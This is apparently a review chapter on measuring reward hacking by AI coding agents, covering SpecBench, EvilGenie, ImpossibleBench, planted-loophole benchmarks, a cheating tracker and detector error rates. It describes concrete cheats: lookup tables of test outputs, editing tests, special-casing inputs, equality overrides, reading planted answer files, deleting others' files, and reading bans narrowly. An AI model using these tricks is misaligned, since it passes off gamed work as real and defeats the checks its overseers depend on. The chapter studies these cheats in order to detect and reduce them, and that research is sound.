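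The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. For a database, separate visible tests check whether it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test may ask for all three in a single query. The researchers define the "reward hacking gap" of a program *c* as the difference between its two pass rates:

$$\Delta(c)=s_{\text{visible}}(c)-s_{\text{hidden}}(c)$$

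The researchers justify this measure by arguing that the hidden tests add no new requirements. The specification lists every feature and states that people will use the features together. A reference solution passes both sets of tests, so it is possible to pass the hidden ones. Any program that meets the specification would therefore have a gap of zero, and the researchers conclude that a positive gap "reflects the agent gaming the proxy".

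One study ran three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, inside a search loop that repeatedly prompted the agent to improve a program and chose which version to continue from. Visible pass rates were close to 100% in most settings, but hidden pass rates varied widely. Claude Code's hidden pass rate, for example, was roughly 43 to 48 points below its visible pass rate under all three search strategies.

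The gap was larger on larger tasks. Its 90th percentile, the level that one run in ten exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution (the abstract gives 28). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Models that scored lower on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge also had larger gaps.

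In one run, Codex unmistakably hacked the task of writing a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search loop selected the lookup table because it had the higher score on the visible tests.

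A database with a gap of 65 points failed in a different way. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and each piece worked. But the pieces didn't share information, so the grouping code couldn't find a column from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate hacking. When they sorted the generated programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare, and disconnected features and missed edge cases were much more common. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that any positive gap reflects gaming.

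### What an honest programmer would score

Hidden tests that add no requirements are fair, but a programmer can fail them without having gamed the visible ones. Suppose an honest programmer uses the visible tests to get every feature right in isolation, and any two features work together with a probability of 95%, independently of the other pairs. A hidden test that combines four features involves six pairs, so it passes with probability 0.95⁶, or 74%, and the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates is 26 points. For a weaker programmer whose pairs work 85% of the time, the hidden pass rate is 38% and the gap is 62 points. Training the weaker programmer to the level of the stronger one would cut this "reward hacking gap" by more than half, even though neither gamed the tests.

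The same arithmetic could produce the trend with program length. A hidden test that involves eight features of a larger program has 28 pairs of features, and even the stronger programmer would pass it only 24% of the time. Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the number of internal connections, which grows much faster than the number of visible tests.

When the visible pass rate is near 100%, the gap is roughly the hidden failure rate. Larger gaps for weaker models then mean that those models write worse programs. They may also hack more, but the gap doesn't measure that separately. In its 2026 review of the field, *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* describes the gap as a difference in test outcomes, not an observation of hard-coding or tampering.

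In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues came close to testing an honest programmer. They used a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Nobody had tuned the compiler on their tests, so it could not have been written to game the visible ones. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. In nearly all the failures, the compiler accepted an invalid program, such as one that defines the same variable twice, instead of reporting an error.

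The researchers interpret this as a milder case of reward hacking, because the compiler's developers had relied on a different public set of tests, which contains only valid programs. But the same gap would appear if the developers had not yet worked on error messages. The gap is also understated, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from that public set, and the compiler passes all of those. It passed about 66% of the other 149, which would make the gap 31 points.

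If the gap came mainly from gaming, adding combined-feature tests to the visible set should shrink it. The database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the C compiler's grew by 25 points, and the gap barely changed on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some combinations are hard to implement, which is a limit of skill rather than gaming.

A gap can also be small because the program is bad. Codex's real compiler failed most of the hidden tests but had a gap of only 10 points, and compilers that didn't work at all had a gap of zero. A mitigation that stopped an agent from producing working software would therefore get a perfect score on this measure.

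*Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline for how much of a shortfall comes from access to tests. One system wrote fixes for real software bugs, and another independently wrote a test for each bug. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 fixes passed these tests, but 50 (21.8%) of those failed the benchmark's hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 33.0% of the passing fixes failed the hidden tests. None of these failures can be test-gaming, because the fixes had not been fitted to the tests they passed.

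The researchers then showed the models the tests and let them revise the unsuccessful fixes and tests. Among fixes that passed the visible tests, the share that failed the hidden tests rose to 25.5% for Claude and 35.9% for GPT-4o. Most of the newly passing fixes failed the hidden tests, whether or not the models could see the visible test during revision. For Claude, the failure rate was 68% with the test in view and 57% or 72% without it, depending on what other information the model had. Each of these rates is based on 14 to 22 fixes, so the models may still have fitted some fixes to the tests, but the results suggest that the remaining bugs were hard.

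An earlier version of Zhao and colleagues' work used a similar measure to judge a mitigation. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The proxy was the program's speed in isolation, and the hidden measure was the speed of training a whole neural network that used it. The researchers counted a hack whenever the proxy improved and the hidden measure didn't. This rule can count an honest improvement as a hack, because doubling the speed of a step that takes 1% of the training time saves only 0.5% overall, which measurement noise could hide.

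The mitigation was an instruction to the agent to review its own history for signs of exploitation each time it reached a new best score. This lowered the hack rate from 78.5% to 59.1% on these programs but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems. The reduction is ambiguous because a run counts as a hack only if it gains on the proxy. Self-criticism would therefore also lower the rate if it merely discouraged the agent from finding faster programs.

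### Comparing hidden tests with other detectors

*EvilGenie* is more informative about what hidden tests catch, because its researchers also looked at how each program worked. They used 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Each agent had ten minutes per problem and could read and edit everything in its folder, which held the problem statement, a blank solution file, a file of test cases and the script that ran them. The researchers held back a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agents.

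The researchers used three automatic checks. They ran the hidden tests, flagged any change to the test files, and had language models judge the final code. If any check raised a flag, a person decided whether the agent had hacked. Hard-coding answers to test cases and changing the tests to make them easier to pass both counted as hacks. The researchers put "heuristic" solutions in a separate category. One of these worked through small inputs properly but returned 0 for every large input, because 0 was usually right.

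The published percentages for Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, convert to these counts for the 145 problems with unambiguous tests.

| Label | Passed all tests | Passed only the visible tests | Failed a visible test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate attempt | 61 | 2 | 49 | 112 |
| Heuristic solution | 3 | 3 | 24 | 30 |
| Reward hack | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Six programs passed only the visible tests. One was a hack, three were heuristics, and two were legitimate programs that were too slow for a hidden test. An evaluator who labelled all six as hacks would be wrong about the two slow programs on any definition, and also about the three heuristics on the researchers' stricter one.

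The hidden tests also missed two of the three hacks. In those two, Claude had hard-coded the answers to some test cases but still failed other visible ones, so the programs were not among those that pass all the visible tests and fail hidden ones. Three heuristic programs passed every visible and hidden test because the problem's tests covered too few kinds of input. The share of problems fully passed differs by 4.1 percentage points between visible and hidden tests. That gap is about twice the rate of outright hacks (2.1%) and less than a fifth of the combined rate of hacks and heuristics (22.8%).

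In one run, Gemini edited the test script, including removing the time limit, but its solution was correct under the original script, so no hidden test could catch the edit. The check for file changes caught it. That check also flagged five other runs on unambiguous problems in which Gemini deleted test files after passing, apparently to tidy up, so its results also needed human judgment.

The language-model judges did better. On the unambiguous problems that Codex and Claude Code attempted, GPT-4.1 and a version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors. GPT-5 caught every hack but wrongly flagged one honest program that had an adjustable parameter. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four hacks and raised one false alarm. These comparisons depend on very few cases, because the two agents hacked only about a dozen times in all 308 attempts, mostly on ambiguous problems.

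Human review was also limited. People examined the flagged programs and some of the others, 27 problems in total, so many of the heuristic labels must depend on a language model's judgement. If a hack passed all the automatic checks, the human reviewers probably missed it too. The researchers think such a miss is unlikely but warn that contest problems are probably easier to judge than large software projects.

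Nine further problems had ambiguous or incorrect tests, and agents hacked these far more often.

| Agent | Hack rate on 145 unambiguous problems | Hack rate on 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI | 0.7% | 22.2% |

One ambiguous problem asks for any pair of numbers with a certain property. For one input, every pair of the form (A, 1) is correct, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). An agent is very unlikely to pass without copying the expected answer, even if its program is correct. Nine problems are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but agents that rarely hack elsewhere would hack often on a benchmark with many such problems. A developer could considerably reduce the measured hack rate just by correcting the tests.

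GPT-5 made two errors of each kind on the ambiguous problems. It missed two programs that contained special cases to satisfy an incorrect test. The judges saw the problem and the code but not the tests, so the special cases may have looked like honest mistakes.

The researchers later ran ten models with a common set of tools, used GPT-5 as the judge, and dropped the hidden tests. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones hacked less, though the researchers warn that these models may instead hack on harder tasks. Adding more hidden tests for the original problems would not reveal this.

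### When the hidden tests are wrong

Contest problems have short, precise statements, but tests for real software often come from the developers who wrote the original fix, and can reject other correct fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a set of 500 real software bugs whose tests are hidden from the model. The auditors examined 138 problems that the o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

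*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that OpenAI chose these problems because o3 struggled with them, so the percentages don't apply to the whole set. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the successor benchmark, also have broken tests or descriptions. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) mentions a separate effort that revised 102 of those tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow.

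Hidden tests can also be too weak. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified and applied them to 11,041 fixes that had passed the original hidden tests. The new tests rejected about 20% of these fixes (2,184). However, stronger tests can depend on particular behaviour of the reference fix. Before the main evaluation, the researchers found this problem in their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks and had to revise or remove those tests.

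Public tests may not stay hidden from the model, either. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. On one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the software's later release history. A model that has memorized such details can pass hidden tests that an equally skilled model would fail, which narrows the gap between its visible and hidden test scores without any change in its behavior.

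### A performance score and a first filter

Hidden tests are a good measure of true performance if they accept every correct solution, cover the uses that matter and have stayed out of the model's training data, and if developers haven't turned them into another proxy by repeatedly using them to choose between versions. Under these conditions, a mitigation that raises the hidden pass rate has produced better programs. The hidden pass rate is more useful than the gap between the visible and hidden scores, which can shrink because the visible score fell. If the hidden score falls while the visible score rises, as when the lookup table replaced the real compiler, that is strong evidence of hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, with the real compiler as the reference.

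To count hacks, an evaluator needs a second check on how each program works. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* counts a program as a hack only if it passes the ordinary test system, fails a stricter one and contains code for a known exploit. The researchers require the third condition because a program can fail the stricter system for unrelated reasons. The stricter system runs the same test inputs in a protected process, which blocks tampering but not memorized answers. When the study's Qwen models passed the stricter system, it was mostly by hard-coding the test answers, which new inputs would have helped to expose.

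The second check should also cover some programs that the filter doesn't select. In *EvilGenie*, a search restricted to programs that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones would have found two of the five hacks on unambiguous problems. Of the other three, two failed visible tests and one passed all the visible and hidden tests.

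## Unsolvable tasks and planted loopholes

When a program fails hidden tests, someone has to read its code to judge whether the model cheated or made a mistake. Researchers can avoid this by designing tasks in which a hack is easy to recognize. They can make a task impossible to solve honestly, so that the solve rate *s* is zero and the hack rate *h* = (1 − *s*)*p* equals the propensity to hack, *p*. Or they can plant a loophole in an ordinary task and log every use of it.

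*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an early unsolvable task in which Palisade Research told models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, but it hacked in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. The older o1-preview attempted hacks in 36% of 123 runs.

### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes programming tasks unsolvable by changing their tests to contradict the written description. In a task that asks whether a given year is a leap year, a "one-off" change would alter the expected answer for 1900 from no to yes. A "conflicting" change would keep the correct test and add another that expects yes for the same year. Code that follows the full calendar rule would fail in both cases. The paper counts every pass as cheating, so a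 model's cheating rate is its pass rate.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both a one-off and a conflicting change to the tests for each of 103 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. For the bugs, the researchers ran the changed tests on the developers' original fix and on an empty fix. They discarded a change if either fix passed, which removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They didn't check the contest problems this way because those lacked standard solutions.

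The agents could read and edit the tests, although their instructions forbade editing. They could submit up to ten times and learned which tests had failed. The prompt used for the main results instructed them to stop and explain the error if a test contradicted the description, rather than change the code just to pass the test.

GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the one-off bugs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. On the conflicting bugs, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50% of the time and o3 49%. Agents cheated by editing the tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, counting a function's calls so that it could give a different answer the second time, or redefining equality so that a value matched any string. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats on the conflicting bugs, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of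 the four methods in more than 14% of theirs.

### What reduced cheating, and what it cost

Zhong and colleagues also measured how several changes affected the agents' performance on the original, solvable tasks.

| Change | Cheating on impossible tasks | Performance on original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest prompt in place of a loose one, contest problems | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1%, o3 from over 85% to 33% | No significant difference |
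| Option to stop and request human help, bugs | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12%, Claude Opus 4.1 much less | Relatively small decline |
| One submission in place of several, bugs | Average fell from 38% to 33% | Fell from 83% to 80% |
| Read-only tests, bugs | Fell, especially for Claude Opus 4.1 | Better than with hidden tests |
| Hidden tests, bugs | Near zero | Declined |

The last two changes close loopholes, so they provide little evidence about whether a model would use one that remained open. Making tests read-only helped most with Claude Opus 4.1 because that model cheated mainly by editing tests, but it did not prevent special-casing or redefining equality.

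In the standard setup, the prompt told agents to stop when they found a faulty test, but the program running them required a fixed number of turns and kept reporting failures, so an agent that correctly explained the problem had no way to end the task successfully. This apparently accounted for much of GPT-5's 54% rate, which fell to 9% once the agent could hand the task to a person.

The prompt's effect also limits what an evaluator can conclude from *h* = *p*. GPT-5's propensity on the same set of problems was 92% or 1%, depending on a few sentences of instruction. The prompt mattered less on the conflicting bugs, where a looser one raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. The rate therefore depends on the model, its instructions and its options, so evaluators have to test a mitigation with the same prompt and setup as the baseline.

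### Whether every pass is a hack

One objection is that tests that contradict the specification make the instructions contradictory. Programmers often treat tests as part of the specification, so an agent that follows the tests may be making a reasonable guess about what the user wants. Zhong and colleagues answer that their instructions give the specification priority, so passing requires the agent to disobey. That answer is convincing for the strict prompt but less so for the loosest one, which asked agents to follow the description and pass all the tests. However, GPT-5 and o3 also cheated more than 85% of the time under a prompt that left out the request to pass the tests.

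Even under the strict prompt, an agent can disobey only if it notices the contradiction. In one task, the agent had to make Django, a web framework, use new names for two database settings. The changed test required the old name to take priority when a user supplied both. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that gave the old name priority and cited backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. This ambiguity is especially likely with one-off changes, because a program can satisfy a wrong test without any trick.

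Some of the conflicting tasks may also be solvable. In the researchers' own example, an astronomy library named the wrong attribute in an error message. The original test looks for the name of the missing attribute, `random_attr`, and the added test looks for `prop`, the name of the property that tried to use it. Both tests only search for text within the message, so a message saying that `random_attr` was missing while the program evaluated `prop` would pass both, and a user might find it more helpful. The check against the original fix and an empty fix can't detect honest solutions like this one. When the researchers hid the tests, few solutions passed, and they found that most of these seemed general enough to accommodate unexpected tests.

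Other passes break a rule but leave the software correct. In one task, the changed test wrongly asserted that two references pointed to different objects. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the assertion, which corrected the test. The prompt had forbidden any edit to the tests, so this counts as cheating, as does GPT-5's wrapper class that compares equal to every string. A developer who cares whether models follow instructions would count both, but only the wrapper class makes the program less trustworthy. Since Claude models cheated mostly by editing tests, their rates would be easier to interpret if the researchers had counted repairs separately from harmful cheats.

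### Planted answers

Tasks with planted loopholes are still solvable. In the text games from Roth and colleagues, the agent plays using tools that also give it access to a small file system. In single-player games, that file system may contain the answer, or source code with a deliberate bug. For example, one version of Wordle accepts a guess that is too short and fills in the remaining letters from the secret word. In two-player games, the agent can find a file with its opponent's instructions, or one that inserts text into what the opponent sees. The environment automatically flags each of these actions.

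Across 12 models, the average hack rate was 34.8% for the bugs, 17.5% for reading the opponent's instructions, 12.7% for reading the answer and 3.8% for inserting text. A low rate for one loophole didn't predict a low rate for another. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate for the bugs (8%) but inserted text far more often than any other model (31.4%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 exploited the bugs in 36% of runs but never touched either file in the two-player games. Each model had only 25 runs with the bugs, so a single run changes its bug rate by four points, but the differences here are much larger.

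Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, moved the method to 89 practical tasks that an agent carries out through a command line, such as recovering a damaged database. They put the reference solution and the evaluation tests in a folder called `admin/` and installed a monitor that logs every read or write. They then ran five agents with five levels of instruction:

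- no added instruction;
- L0, a warning that the environment may contain a hacking vulnerability, which the agent should avoid;
- L1, a warning about an unspecified information leak;
- L2, a ban on accessing files with solutions or tests;
- L3, a ban on reading the contents of `admin/`.

The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent accessed the planted files. Each figure comes from 85 to 89 runs.

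| Model | No instruction | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider L0 the most realistic condition, because a developer can ask an agent not to hack but can't name a loophole that nobody has found yet. The general warning roughly halved the hacking rate for four models. Gemini's rate was 12 points higher with the warning, but each set had fewer than 90 runs, so the difference could be due to chance. The results table doesn't give solve rates, so it doesn't show whether the warnings also made agents worse at the tasks.

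The rates are a lower bound on reward hacking because the monitor checks only the planted files, so an agent that exploits the grader in some other way is counted as honest. To reduce this problem, the researchers used a revised release of the underlying benchmark, in which the maintainers had corrected 28 tasks after a community review.

But this is a lower bound only if every recorded access is a hack. The paper says a note in the folder tells agents not to explore it, but the note's printed text only explains what the solution and test files are for. So in runs without an added instruction, nothing told the agents to stay out. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the work without them. That run is a poor measure of its programming skill, but it is hardly deception. An agent may also open a file by accident or out of curiosity,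 as Roth and colleagues acknowledge of their games. They argue that most hacks are deliberate, because models often describe the exploit in their reasoning and, once they have used it, almost always use it again in later games. The repetition is weaker evidence than the reasoning, since a model that remembers where the answer is doesn't need to look for it again.

The results for L2 and L3 are easier to interpret because the instructions explicitly ban the conduct. Four of the five models almost always complied with the ban. They may have engaged in the conduct more often under vaguer instructions because they interpreted what was allowed loosely. Under L0, Gemini reasoned that applying the reference solution "constitutes valid problem-solving". Under L1, Claude Opus 5 consulted the solution's method, reasoning that this was different from looking up the answer.

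### The Gray Swan tracker

Both of these benchmarks test one family of loopholes at a time. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers a wider range. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. For example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and filed no report. This definition is broader than one based on rigged tests and may sometimes include recklessness as well as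 gaming.

Scores ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. They were 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

If every scenario had exactly five runs, each cheating run would add 0.8 percentage points to the score (20% averaged over 25 scenarios), and all scores would be multiples of 0.8%. A score of 4.1% is not a multiple of 0.8%, so the number of runs must vary between scenarios. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

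An interval that wide leaves the order of the best models uncertain. Even if GPT-6.2 Astra had cheated once in 125 independent runs, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 4.4%. The difference between Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon could also be due to chance. The ten-point improvement from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is probably real, and sampling error could not plausibly explain the gap between 4.1% and 50.9%. Repeated runs of one scenario also tend to end the same way, so 125 runs spread across 25 scenarios provide less evidence about new situations than 125 different scenarios would.

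When a model already hacks rarely, researchers need many more runs to show that a mitigation works. They need about 40 independent runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hacking rate from 60% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a fall from 4% to 2%, also a halving, they need more than 1,100 runs of each model.

The tracker's score also divides by all runs, so a model can improve its score just by getting stuck less often. Gray Swan's ranking is useful to customers choosing an agent for similar work, but it doesn't isolate a model's propensity to hack the way unsolvable tasks are supposed to.

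### Why abler models can look better or worse

On ImpossibleBench, models that did better on the original tasks generally cheated more. On SpecBench, where visible tests check single features and hidden tests combine them, more capable models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores. Zhao and colleagues call that gap a measure of reward hacking, so the two benchmarks' results seem to conflict on whether hacking gets worse as models improve.

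The designs could produce both trends even if the models were equally willing to cheat. ImpossibleBench counts only cheats that pass. Unless the agent edits away the other tests, it must also fix the real bug, or write most of the real program, for a trick on the contradictory test to earn a pass. Two models that both try to cheat on 60% of impossible tasks could therefore get different scores if one is better at the rest of the work. On SpecBench, two models that never game the tests could also get different scores if a hidden test combines four features, as in the earlier example of the honest programmers.

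| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to cheat on an impossible task | 60% | 60% |
| Can do the rest of the task | 40% | 90% |
| **Cheating rate on ImpossibleBench** | **24%** | **54%** |
| Chance that any two features work together | 85% | 95% |
| **Gap on SpecBench** | **62 points** | **26 points** |

The stronger model looks more than twice as dishonest on one benchmark and less than half as dishonest on the other. ImpossibleBench therefore removes only part of the effect of skill from the measurement. A model can't lower its cheating rate by solving more tasks, but its rate may fall just because a mitigation has made it too weak at programming to cheat successfully, so the evaluator also needs the results on the original tasks. A better comparison would include only impossible tasks whose original versions the model can solve. In the table, that gives 24/40 and 54/90,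 or 60% for both models.

Zhong and colleagues' results on task difficulty fit this account. They expected more cheating on harder bugs but found more on easier ones, and they suggest that even an agent looking for a shortcut needs time to understand complicated code. In the terminal tasks, by contrast, Roth and colleagues found more hacking on harder tasks. Copying a planted solution takes about the same effort however hard the task is, while honest work takes much longer on harder ones. However, agents don't seem to wait for honest work to fail before turning to the planted files. In half of the L0 runs with a hack, the first hack came in the first quarter of the run.

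Skill only partly explains how often models cheat. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 are more capable than Claude Sonnet 3.7 but cheated less on the impossible bugs, which suggests that training had also changed how inclined they were to cheat. On contest problems, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time under loose prompts, but under the strictest prompt GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. In the text games, ability and hacking are only weakly related. Across the 12 models, the correlation between average hack rate and win rate without hacks is 0.33, or 0.08 excluding Gemma 4 31B, which won least often.

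In tests by Roth and colleagues, four more recent models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2) also came close to the maximum cheating rate on ImpossibleBench, cheating on 78% to 100% of tasks. The same models hacked at most 2% of the time on EvilGenie, where most problems have correct tests. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often in the terminal tasks but least often on ImpossibleBench. These high ImpossibleBench rates don't show that models have become more dishonest since GPT-5, because Roth and colleagues don't report which prompt or task version they used, and GPT-5's own rate ranged from 1% to 92%.

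### Loopholes that models miss or recognize

A planted loophole measures propensity only among models that find it. Roth and colleagues varied how well they hid the answer file in Wordle, from a location stated in the prompt to an encrypted file in a crowded set of folders. Hacking fell as the file became harder to find. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the answer in every run when the prompt gave its location, and in no run at any other level. At the next level, the file was in the agent's home folder, where a single command would have listed it. These two models may not have looked, or they may have taken the mention in the prompt as permission. Either way, a hack rate of zero doesn't show that they would leave the answer alone after finding it. An evaluator could separate finding the file from choosing to use it by logging when an agent first sees the file's name and calculating the hack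 rate only among runs where that happens.

A model may also recognize a planted loophole as a test. The note in the `admin/` folder describes the files as validating "benchmark tasks", so an agent that reads it can tell it is in a benchmark. Contradictory tests are conspicuous too. A model that behaves well whenever it sees such signs would get a low hacking rate without being any safer in ordinary work. Publication adds to the risk. Roth and colleagues released all 89 terminal environments and 2,225 transcripts, which other researchers can reuse but developers may also include in training data, deliberately or not. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason, which makes its results harder for outsiders to check.

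Developers can also fit a mitigation too closely to the kind of loophole that was planted. Naming the folder in the prompt cut access to it to 4.5% or less for four of the models and to 16.3% for Gemini. The general warning, the only kind that can be given for an unknown loophole, left rates of 12% to 60%. Models can also interpret a specific ban narrowly. Under L3, GLM-5.2 ran the solution and test scripts in `admin/`, then reasoned that its instructions prohibited reading them but not running them. A mitigation trained on planted answer files could fail in the same way when the loophole is a bug in the rules or an editable test. The text games show that rates for one loophole don't predict rates for another, so a fair trial would reserve at least one kind of loophole for the final evaluation.

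Nearly all these figures come from agents that work alone or against an opponent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and the rate reached 94% when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Cheating also continued on a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. A mitigation tested only on single agents could therefore show a hack rate near zero and still fail in a team whose members can see a successful cheat.

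## Labelling transcripts and auditing released models

Evaluators who plant a loophole can log every use of it. Ordinary tasks have no such log, so measuring a hack rate requires deciding from each run's transcript, the record of what the model wrote and did, whether the model hacked. Few teams have the resources to read thousands of long transcripts by hand, so most use a detector, such as a list of suspicious phrases or another language model, and have people check some of its labels. Any labelling mistakes left uncorrected affect the measured hack rate.

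### How detector errors change a hack rate

A detector's sensitivity, Se, is the share of hacks that it flags. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of honest runs that it leaves unflagged. If the true hack rate is *h*, the detector correctly flags *h* × Se of all runs and wrongly flags (1 − *h*)(1 − Sp) of them. The observed rate *m* is the sum:

$$m=h\,\mathrm{Se}+(1-h)(1-\mathrm{Sp})$$

Solving for *h* gives a correction:

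$$h=\frac{m-(1-\mathrm{Sp})}{\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1}$$

The correction works only if Se + Sp is greater than 1. When the sum is exactly 1, the detector flags hacks and honest runs equally often, so its flags carry no information.

Suppose a model hacks in 30% of runs, and the detector flags 90% of hacks and 5% of honest runs. After the developer applies a mitigation, hacking falls to 25% of runs, but the detector now flags only 40% of hacks.

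| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True hack rate | 30% | 25% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 40% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% |
| Observed rate | 30.5% | 13.75% |
| Observed rate, corrected with the old sensitivity | 30% | 10.3% |

The developer would report that hacking had fallen by about two-thirds, when it had fallen by a sixth. If sensitivity had stayed at 90%, the observed rate after the mitigation would have been 26.25%. So about 4 points of the 17-point drop in the observed rate come from less hacking, and the other 13 come from lower sensitivity.

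Training a model against a detector can cause this kind of loss. Sensitivity can also fall because a new model leaves less evidence in its transcripts. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives an example. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much to reason before each action, and it rarely wrote down any reasoning for the actions that AISI classed as cheating. A detector that looks for incriminating thoughts would find few in that model's transcripts.

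The evaluator can notice lost sensitivity by reading a random sample of unflagged runs. In the example, hacks make up 4.3% of the unflagged runs before the mitigation and 17.4% afterwards, so a careful reader of 100 unflagged transcripts would find about four hacks before and 17 after. This works less well when hacks are rare. If 0.3% of runs contain a missed hack, a sample of 100 has only a 26% chance of including one. NIST also warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating.

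False alarms matter most when hacks are rare. With the original detector, a fall in the true rate from 2% to 1% lowers the observed rate only from 6.7% to 5.9%, and 85% of the flags at the lower rate are false. People can fix this by checking every flag and discarding the false ones, which brings specificity close to 1. The observed rate is then *h* × Se, a lower bound on the true rate.

Lower bounds on two models' hacking rates don't show which model hacks less. Suppose reviewers confirm detector-flagged hacks in 14% of one model's runs and 8% of another's. If the detector caught 90% of the first model's hacks and 45% of the second's, the true rates are 15.6% and 17.8%, and the ranking reverses.

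### The Dreadnode audit

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the security company Dreadnode used transcript labels to test whether instructions could stop released models from cheating on Cybench. This benchmark consists of puzzles from past hacking competitions. To solve a puzzle, the model has to find a secret string, called the flag, usually by exploiting a deliberately vulnerable system.

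The researchers ran 22 models from seven developers on 23 puzzles of medium difficulty. Each model tried each puzzle once under each of three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. A run could last up to 30 minutes, and the model's tools included web search. The baseline prompt had no rule about cheating. The standard prompt asked the model to solve the puzzle legitimately, without searching for the solution online or reading the flag from the test system's files. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden actions, warned that the evaluation was monitored and threatened automatic failure.

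Kouremetis and colleagues counted it as cheating when an agent looked online for a published solution or searched its own machine for the answer, even if it found nothing. Researching a general technique did not count.

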